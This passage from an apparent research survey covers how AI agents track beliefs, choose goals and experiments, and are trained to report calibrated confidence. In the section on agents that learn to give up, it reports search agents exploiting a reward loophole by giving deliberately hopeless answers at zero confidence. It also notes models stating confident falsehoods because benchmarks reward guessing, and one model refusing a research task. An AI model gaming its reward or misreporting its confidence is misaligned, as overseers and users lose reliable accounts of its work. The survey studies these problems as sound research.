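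On three kinds of text adventure, this method raised the average success rate from 58.3% to 72.8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 74.0% to 79.3% for one with 4 billion. The lower figures are for models trained to choose actions directly from the history. On cooking games, though, the larger model succeeded 69.0% of the time, against 75.5% for its direct-action counterpart. When the researchers allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", the averages fell to 68.3% for the smaller model and 65.3% for the larger. Degrees of certainty therefore seem to help the acting model, especially the larger one.

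The evidence that these labels are well calibrated is weaker. After the researchers converted them to probabilities, the larger model's Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps. Singh and colleagues describe this as better than chance, but always answering 50% would score better, at 0.25. The score is poor partly because the conversion counts "unknown" as a probability of about zero, although the label means that the agent has no evidence, and more than half of the claims with that label were true. The improvement over time may also be partly because the share of "confirmed" claims grew from 21% to 52%, since an agent can easily be right about what it has just seen.

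All of these labels describe the game world. The belief model's output is not allowed to refer to plans or future actions, and the design has no step in which the acting model estimates how likely it is to succeed.

### Tracking what is still missing

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the agent's beliefs with a list of gaps, which are things the agent still needs to learn or do. The agent works on one gap at a time. After each step, a checker looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for beliefs the evidence doesn't support.

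The system also watches for periods in which the agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. Over the last eight updates, it calculates a health score,

$$H = 1 - \max_{X}\bigl[P_X \max(S,R)\bigr],$$

where $P_X$ is the share of gaps of type $X$ that have stayed open throughout, $S$ is the share of updates without progress, and $R$ measures how often the same picture of the world recurs. The system intervenes when $H$ is 0.25 or lower. If every gap has stayed open and seven of the eight updates brought no progress, $H$ is at most 0.125, which is low enough. In diagnosis tasks, a large enough change in confidence counts as progress in either direction, so a finding that casts doubt on the leading explanation can count too.

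In one such task, an agent had to explain why an inventory service was slow. It couldn't tell whether requests were waiting for the database or being held up inside the service's own software, and further log searches didn't show which. At step 22, the system detected the stall and prompted the agent to stop repeating itself and find evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. The agent chose to check processor activity. After three more unproductive actions, it found that activity had risen during the incident, which favoured a delay inside the software, and it submitted the correct diagnosis. Luo and colleagues note that this evidence alone did not establish the exact type of fault.

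The method beat five alternatives on all four benchmarks with each of three models. The gain over the best alternative ranged from 1.5 percentage points, for GLM-5.3 on ALFWorld, to 16.4 points, for Qwen3.7-Plus on the same tasks. Without stall detection, Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 88.8% to 73.1%, barely above the best alternative's 72.4%. On those tasks, the agent apparently had to notice when it was getting nowhere, as well as write down its beliefs and check them for contradictions.

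On the benchmark of service faults, the method raised Qwen's accuracy from 24.3% to 38.8% compared with an agent that simply reread its history, but it used five times as many tokens. All the methods had the same limit on actions, but not on tokens. An ordinary agent might have done as well by making five separate attempts and keeping the answer it was most sure of. Restarting worked in Li and colleagues' experiments, so this is worth testing, at least where an agent's final confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is correct.

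A consistent set of beliefs can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that in many of the wrong diagnoses on a benchmark of medical cases, the agent had received correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. Checking for contradictions would not catch that kind of mistake, and an agent that doesn't know what a test result means may not realize that it lacks this knowledge.

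## Agents that choose what to learn next

An agent that lacks a skill its task needs may be able to learn it through practice, but then it has to decide what to practise. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. Much of the work on these agents comes from developmental robotics, which is inspired by how children explore without anyone setting them tasks.

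An autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, needs to estimate its competence at each goal, or it may keep practising what it can already do. It also needs to know how fast that competence is changing. Suppose a software agent now succeeds at 40% of both database repairs and network repairs. A month ago, it succeeded at 10% of database repairs and 40% of network repairs. It will probably gain more from practising database repairs, since it has been improving at those.

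Learning progress is the change in estimated competence on a goal over time. If $\hat c_g(t)$ is the agent's estimated chance of achieving goal $g$ at time $t$, its learning progress over an interval $\tau$ is

$$\text{LP}_g(t) = \hat c_g(t) - \hat c_g(t-\tau).$$

The idea was first applied to prediction. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, a robot seeks out situations where it is learning fastest. It starts with easy ones, moves on to harder ones and avoids those where it can't learn anything. The version in Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) measures progress as the fall in the robot's average prediction error. Later researchers extended the measure to competence, as *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) explains.

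### Three goals and three rules

Suppose the software agent has made two batches of 100 attempts at each of three kinds of task. It has mastered releasing updates to a test server, but the server drops 15% of connections at random. It can't fix faults in a library it has no permission to change. It is slowly getting better at repairing timing errors.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Uncertainty about the next attempt | Failure rate | Learning progress |
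|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the test server (mastered) | 85% | 85% | 0.61 bits | 15% | 0 points |
| Fix the locked library (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 100% | 0 points |
| Repair timing errors (improving) | 2% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 90% | 8 points |

An agent that picks the goal with the least predictable outcome will keep releasing updates to the test server, although the remaining uncertainty comes from the connection and practice won't remove it. An agent that picks the hardest goal will spend all its time on the locked library. Only an agent that follows learning progress will practise repairing timing errors. The ideal planner avoids this wasted effort by gathering information only when that is likely to improve its results.

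People also waste time on tasks they cannot learn. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 volunteers guessed which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing complexity, while the fourth family's preferences were random. After a short introduction to each family, the volunteers could divide 250 rounds among the families however they wished. The researchers told about half of the volunteers to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. This group spent 37% of its rounds on the random family, compared with 23% for the other volunteers.

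A model that combined success rate and learning progress fitted the volunteers' choices better than a model with either one alone. Of those who mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. But Ten and colleagues inferred these strategies from people's choices rather than assigning them. Some of the difference may reflect ability, because quick learners have more progress to follow.

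Learning progress is also hard to measure. With 20 attempts in each batch instead of 100, the success rate on the test server would typically shift by about nine points by chance, which is more than the agent's real progress on timing errors. An agent with 10,000 possible goals would need 400,000 attempts to collect two batches of 20 on each.

### Estimating progress without trying everything

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) present a method for language-model agents that have too many goals to test one by one. They tested it in Little-Zoo, a simulated world described in text, where the agent can be asked to pick up objects or to grow plants and animals. A plant needs water, a herbivore needs a grown plant, and a carnivore needs a grown herbivore, so the agent must complete every earlier stage to raise a lion. About 80% of the goals are impossible, for example because the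 scene lacks something the agent needs, so an agent that chose goals at random would waste most of its attempts.

The agent runs on a small language model with 248 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning as it attempts goals. MAGELLAN adds a competence estimator, in which the language model turns a goal's description into an internal representation (a list of numbers) and a small neural network converts that into a probability of success. After each attempt, the system trains the estimator on whether the agent succeeded. This resembles P(IK), which also came from an extra output trained on a model's own results, but MAGELLAN's estimates have to change as the agent learns.

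MAGELLAN calculates learning progress by giving the same goal to the current version of its estimator and a saved earlier version, then taking the difference between their estimates. It ignores the sign of the difference, so the agent also tends to practice goals it is getting worse at, which helps if it has begun to forget a skill.

The estimator works from representations of goals, so what the agent learns about one goal can change its estimates for similar ones. Suppose it has been learning to grow tomatoes, and its estimated chance of success has risen from 10% to 60%. Its estimate for carrots, which it has never tried to grow, might rise from 10% to 50% because the descriptions are similar, giving an estimated progress of 40 percentage points. If carrots turn out to be harder, a few failures will correct the estimate. Training also adjusts the representations so that they can separate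 goals that sound alike but differ in difficulty.

The agent usually samples goals in proportion to their estimated progress, so a goal with 40 points of progress is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with five. The agent also chooses some goals at random, because a goal it hasn't started to learn shows no progress, just like an impossible one. For example, its success rate at raising lions will stay at zero until it can raise the animals they eat, so if it practised only where it had measured progress, it might never try to raise lions.

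*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people can sometimes sense progress before their performance changes, by using what they know about their actions and surroundings. A software agent that has just worked out why a timing error occurs would have made this kind of progress, even if its next repair also failed. MAGELLAN learns only from successes and failures, so it can't detect such progress directly.

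### How well it worked

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with random choice and with older methods of estimating progress. One older method stops at intervals to test the agent on its goals, which gives good estimates but takes many extra attempts. Another compares recent practice attempts on a goal with earlier ones, which needs no extra attempts but provides little evidence about goals the agent has rarely tried. The researchers also gave some older methods an advantage by having experts sort the goals into groups, so that each attempt counted as evidence about a whole group.

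MAGELLAN was the only method that allowed the agent to fully master a large goal space that changed over time. The agent counted as having mastered a category of goals once its success rate passed 90%. When new goals replaced old ones, MAGELLAN could estimate the agent's competence at them from their similarity to familiar goals, so it did not have to start again.

Such an agent clearly uses an estimate of its own ability to direct what it does, but the estimate need not be well calibrated. If the estimate for a goal were 20 points too high both before and after practice, the errors would cancel and the agent would still measure its learning progress correctly. It would choose the right goal to practise, but it would be overconfident if it had to decide whether to promise someone a result.

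### Goals the agent has never represented

MAGELLAN chooses among goals that the researchers supply, and the new goals in its tests all came from known categories. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) identifies this as a general limit: an agent can sample goals only from a goal space already known. The competence estimator needs a description of a goal as input, so it cannot assess a goal that has no description.

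Colas and colleagues define a goal as a representation paired with a function that measures progress towards it. A language-model agent could represent new goals by writing descriptions of them, but it would also need the function. Little-Zoo supplies that function by telling the agent whether it has succeeded. The software agent might think of the goal "make the code easier for newcomers to understand" but have no way to tell whether it was getting closer.

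The agent might notice that a kind of goal is missing when its existing goals can't explain what is happening. If Little-Zoo's water became polluted and plants stopped growing, the agent's competence would drop on every goal that involves a plant at the same time. A person would probably look for a common cause and form a new goal, such as cleaning the water. MAGELLAN would lower its competence estimates and send the agent back to the same plants, because it prompts practice on goals where competence has fallen. To do better, the agent would have to treat the pattern of failures as evidence that its list of goals is incomplete, much as the tiger agent could treat sounds that disagree too often as evidence that its model is wrong.

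Real work also offers far more possible goals than Little-Zoo, because tasks can combine in many ways. *HERAKLES* (2025) addresses this by turning goals the agent has mastered into skills it can reuse as single steps. That makes later goals easier to reach, but the agent still has to decide which ones to pursue.

*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) divides metacognitive learning into knowing one's abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the plan worked. It distinguishes agents that do these things themselves from agents that follow a process people programmed. MAGELLAN learns about its own abilities, but people designed its rule for choosing goals, and the agent can't revise that rule even if it turns out to be a poor one.

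### Choosing experiments

Researchers also have to decide what to find out next, usually without enough time or computing power to try everything. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The problem in each task is fixed, but the model chooses which experiments to run.

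To keep the tasks out of training data, Jaffe and Sherburn published only one example task, which they didn't use. In it, the researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool is full of spam and menus, and has only 12 million tokens of Zulu. The score is a small model's average prediction error across the nine languages. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share, as a baseline.

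TasteVal separates choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. It is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. One monitoring model blocks instructions that are too vague or that dictate code, and another blocks reports that include research advice. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The Researcher sees a validation score after each submission but never the final test score.

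Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder and budgets as the models, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

The main measure is how much experimental computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Models made six attempts at each task. Comparing a model directly with humans becomes less informative once it has passed the best human score, so for the newest models Jaffe and Sherburn first calculate efficiency relative to Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result to the human scale.

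| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 | 37 |

The final result is scored on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, but its final results were only 14% better. It refused one of the eight tasks, and excluding that task for everyone hardly changed its efficiency multiplier (2.25). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 in model use and computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including salary.

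The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in the estimate for any one model, which has a wide interval because multipliers vary enormously from task to task.

### Good choices without calibrated reports

These results are good evidence that Opus 5.5 directs this kind of inquiry well. Every Researcher had the same chip and the same Coder, so a model could win only by choosing experiments that led to better solutions, and uninformative experiments used up its budget. Programming skill may still have helped indirectly, but Opus 4.8's multiplier was about the same when it did both jobs itself (0.80, compared with 0.84).

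Some of the efficiency may come from knowing a lot about machine learning rather than from recognising what the model doesn't know, since a Researcher that already knows which methods work will need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions. Most of those from the more efficient runs combined published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature.

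Choosing experiments well doesn't require calibrated confidence either, because a Researcher that ranks its ideas correctly will try them in the same order even if its estimates are too high. Overconfidence would matter if the Researcher had to decide when to stop, but TasteVal requires every Researcher to use its whole computing budget. Researchers also don't have to report the probability that an experiment will work or that a conclusion is right.

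Some evidence suggests that models are worse at judging their own uncertainty than at choosing what to learn next. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell a real gain from luck.

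In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Better predictions help an agent skip experiments whose results it can foresee. But the models gave each prediction as a single number with no range, so the test doesn't show whether they knew which predictions to trust.

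More thinking also seems to replace some experiments, as one would expect if part of a Researcher's doubt is logical uncertainty. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest effort setting to 1.29 at its highest. In another version, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. At the highest setting, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Checking those predictions against the results would be a simple way to study calibration on open-ended work.

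### When nobody supplies the score or the problem

The TasteVal tasks are less open-ended than most research because the Researcher can see a score that closely tracks its goal. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The software agent similarly has to devise its own test when it decides how to measure reliability.

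TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and other studies suggest that models are weaker at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Such judgments are hard to score because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experienced researchers had preferred one proposal to the other, and estimates that other researchers would agree with them only 77% of the time. Experts can also be wrong about which project will succeed, so agreement with them is a weaker standard than results.

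*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by language-model agents with the ideas that researchers in the same fields went on to pursue. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and populations of agents up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. The agents were better at finding the general directions a field was exploring than at turning them into the specific approaches people chose. An agent can therefore recognise that payment code is a promising area and still pick the wrong thing to do there.

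## Training models to report calibrated confidence

MAGELLAN's agent learned how competent it was from its own successes and failures. Researchers can train a language model's stated confidence in much the same way, but most tests of language models discourage calibrated confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep producing confident falsehoods because the scores developers try to raise reward guessing.

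### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should answer even when it is only 1% sure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a coding agent that submits a broken patch scores the same as one that reports it couldn't find a fix.

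Their remedy is to make errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6. (The paper gives the penalty for this case as two points, but its formula gives three. A penalty of two would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

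Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to deduct marks for wrong answers, as some school examinations have long done, and to state in the question the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise, which they call behavioural calibration. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily will win under some penalties and a more cautious one under others, regardless of their knowledge. The models that Kumaran and colleagues gave explicit thresholds fell far short of behavioural calibration.

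Better scoring removes a reason to guess, but it doesn't give a model an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Some errors also come from an earlier stage of training. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

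### A reward for the right figure

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models on the confidence figure itself. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2,$$

or correctness minus the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

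If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the first gives a reward of 0.36 and the second gives 0.09.

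This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Multiplying the scores in that scheme by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, without changing when the model should answer. If an examiner picks $t$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever $q$ is above $t$, its average score is $q - q^2/2$ if its answer is right and $-q^2/2$ if it is wrong, which is exactly half of $R$. Training on $R$ is therefore in effect training on the rescaled penalty scheme averaged over all thresholds.

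The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a calibrated model would lose 0.24 on average with the 60% answer and 0.21 with the 30% answer, so training would favor the worse answer. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would do better than either, because it would lose nothing. Adding a point for correctness doesn't fix every scoring rule. The logarithmic score also gives the lowest average penalty when confidence matches the true probability, but its penalties have no upper limit. If Damani and colleagues had used it instead of the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer would have scored higher on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

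### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence figure. For comparison, they trained another copy on correctness alone, and a separate model to estimate the probability that this copy's answers were right. They then tested the models on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

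| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone made the model much better at HotpotQA but left its confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward gave nearly the same accuracy and far better confidence estimates. Its calibration error was 0.03, but a model could match that by stating 62% every time. Doing so would give a Brier score of about 0.235, slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21, so the trained model had learned a little about individual questions. The average probability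 of the tokens in the answer ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, though this fell to 0.60 on the other datasets.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the combined reward to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

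In a separate run on mathematics problems, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate judge had the same calibration error but was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A warm-up on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model raised the trained model's AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the warm-up erased some of its earlier training.

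The trained models were still overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When the HotpotQA model gave several different answers to the same question, its confidence figures for them often added up to more than 100%. The training method may be partly responsible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this method gives feedback only on confidence figures the model happens to produce. If a model nearly always writes "90%", it gets little feedback on how "30%" would have been rewarded.

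### Accuracy or consistency

Good scores don't show what a model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. As with P(IK), an added output made the prediction before the model answered. This output was trained to match the probability the original model gave to the correct option. The researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training set.

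The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the held-out topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probability is on one option. Consistency is $1 - H/\log M$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers and $M$ is the number of options. It is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

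On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The opposite was true on held-out arithmetic, where the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Those arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, very similar to the sums and harder multiplications in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency rather than accuracy.

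The difference matters most when a model makes the same error every time. Suppose a model gives John Adams a 97% probability of being the third US president, and gives Thomas Jefferson and two other options 1% each. Its accuracy on this question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88, the same as if it had given Jefferson 97%, so confidence that tracks consistency is high in both cases. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), even though its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

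A model can be well calibrated even if its errors are consistent. If it always gives the same answer to each of 100 unfamiliar questions and gets 85 right, then 85% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify the 15 wrong ones.

Consistency tracking also appeared early in training. On science and medicine, the models learned their accuracy on particular training questions only later, and that knowledge did not carry over to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare this knowledge of accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer, whereas the model reads consistency from its own state. The network computes answer probabilities at its end, so the researchers moved the added output to the middle to check that it wasn't just copying them. The predictions still followed consistency, but most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic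 disappeared.

The experiment used modestly sized models that answered without written reasoning, so a model that can work through a problem may catch some errors that these could not. The results still offer a plausible reason why calibration training often transfers only in part. A model can use its sense of how settled an answer is on any subject, but a record of its past mistakes helps only on subjects close to those where it made them.

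### Recognising newly learned facts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (February 2026), Park, Meyerson and colleagues are more optimistic about how far such training reaches. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate session, whether the models knew the answers. Their training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, tests each copy on both kinds of question, and moves the model towards the copies that score best.

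| | Model replies that it knows | Model replies that it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Its answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

A model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $2p$ on average by replying that it knows and 1 by replying that it doesn't, so it should claim to know only when $p$ is above one-half. This reward trains the model to apply a single threshold, whereas the one used by Damani and colleagues trains it to report confidence across the whole scale. Yet training with the single threshold also improved the underlying confidence signal. Three Qwen2.5 models reached an AUROC of about 0.75 after training, with confidence measured by the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the 3-billion-parameter model had started at 0.60.

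The improvement carried over to a format the training never used. Park and colleagues added a line to the question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of cases where it either answered correctly or declined a question it would have got wrong rose from 60% to 78%.

Park and colleagues also taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about invented events, using half of a set of questions and answers, and then trained it to judge whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. It became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts too, although the judgment training had not included them. Its score on type-2 $d'$, a measure where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate, rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model was drawing on its own knowledge and not just reacting to familiar names.

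The result fits what Yax and colleagues found, because a model's answers should be consistent for facts it has just been trained on and scattered for facts it never saw. But the result doesn't fully rule out familiarity. The model answered about 51% of the questions correctly after training on half of them, so its correct answers were probably mostly to those questions, and it could have done well by recognising them. A harder test would train a model on wrong answers about some invented facts, since a model that tracks consistency would report knowing those too.

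### Agents that learn to give up

An agent's tools can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model's confidence with and without tools on questions it got wrong both times. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence was 88% without tools and 95% after training to use a search engine. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 87% after training to run code. They suggest that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search almost always returns some text, which the agent takes as a sign that it has found the answer.

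When Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration improved greatly, but accuracy often collapsed. The 3-billion-parameter agent's calibration error on the factual questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. They attribute the drop to a loophole that lets the agent fail safely by giving a wrong answer with no confidence.

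This doesn't contradict the proof that the reward favours the answer most likely to be right, because the proof compares answers whose confidence is already correct. The average reward, $2pq - q^2$, is negative whenever the stated confidence $q$ is more than twice the true chance of success $p$. An agent that is right 40% of the time but states 90% loses 0.09 on average. It can avoid the loss by lowering its confidence to 40%, which earns 0.16, or by giving a hopeless answer at 0%, which earns nothing. If it learns the second option first, it may stop trying before it learns to judge its chances.

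Xuan and colleagues closed the loophole with a reward that always pays more for a right answer than for a wrong one:

$$R' = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if right,}\\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If the two weights are equal, this is the earlier reward multiplied by $\beta$, plus an extra point for a correct answer. With $\beta = 1$, the agent that states 90% and is right 40% of the time now gets an average reward of 0.31, so giving up is no longer the better strategy. The trained 3-billion-parameter agent got 45.5% of the factual questions right, slightly more than before, but its calibration error fell only to 0.30 and its AUROC rose only to 0.70. Some of the good calibration under the earlier reward apparently came from questions the agent made no real attempt to answer.

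### One result for every step

In these search tasks, the agent states its confidence once, at the end. When an agent states its confidence partway through a task, the result that would confirm or refute that estimate may arrive dozens of actions later. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) observes that most methods derive an agent's confidence from its last action alone. It instead uses the token probabilities from the whole run.

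*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains the confidence that an agent reports at each step of a task. A 7-billion-parameter agent attempted each household task in ALFWorld six times, and the Brier score compared its confidence at every step with the attempt's final outcome. Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no clear change in how often the agent succeeded.

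Much of that gain came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 6% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failed attempts ran roughly four times as long. Confidence of 6% is therefore right for the average step but far too low at the start of a task.

Discrimination also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, but it did not clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

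The way the training assigns credit helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers confidence at every step, including sensible steps, and the agent learns that the task is hard. It can learn what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones only from tasks that have both. On a different set of text games, the agent became slightly better at comparing attempts at the same task over their first three steps, but not over their full length.

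### Predictions that change the result

In real use, the confidence figure would trigger a check, a request for help or a decision to stop, which it did not do in these experiments. Acting on the figure can make it wrong. Suppose the software agent has a 60% chance of fixing the payment module if it submits its patch immediately, and an 85% chance if it runs more tests first. At 60% confidence it runs the tests, and it succeeds 85% of the time. Training on these results then teaches it to state 85%. If it skips the tests because 85% is high enough, its chance of success drops back to 60%.

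One solution is to ask the agent to estimate both its chance of success if it submits now and its chance if it tests first. The agent can also use the difference to decide whether testing is worth the time. To train both estimates, researchers would sometimes have to choose the action for the agent, regardless of its confidence, so that each estimate could be compared with actual results. Choosing for the agent would also reveal unjustified pessimism, which it can't discover from tasks it declines.

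An agent that chooses its own tasks can also raise its score by picking easy ones, without judging itself any better. Suppose the software agent can correct a spelling mistake with a 99% chance of success or rewrite the payment module with a 50% chance. If only correctness counted, the correction would be worth about twice as much as the rewrite. Under the reward from Damani and colleagues, a calibrated agent with a chance $p$ of success earns $p^2$ on average. The correction then earns 0.98 and the rewrite 0.25, almost a fourfold difference. The Brier score alone also favors easy tasks, because their results are more predictable.

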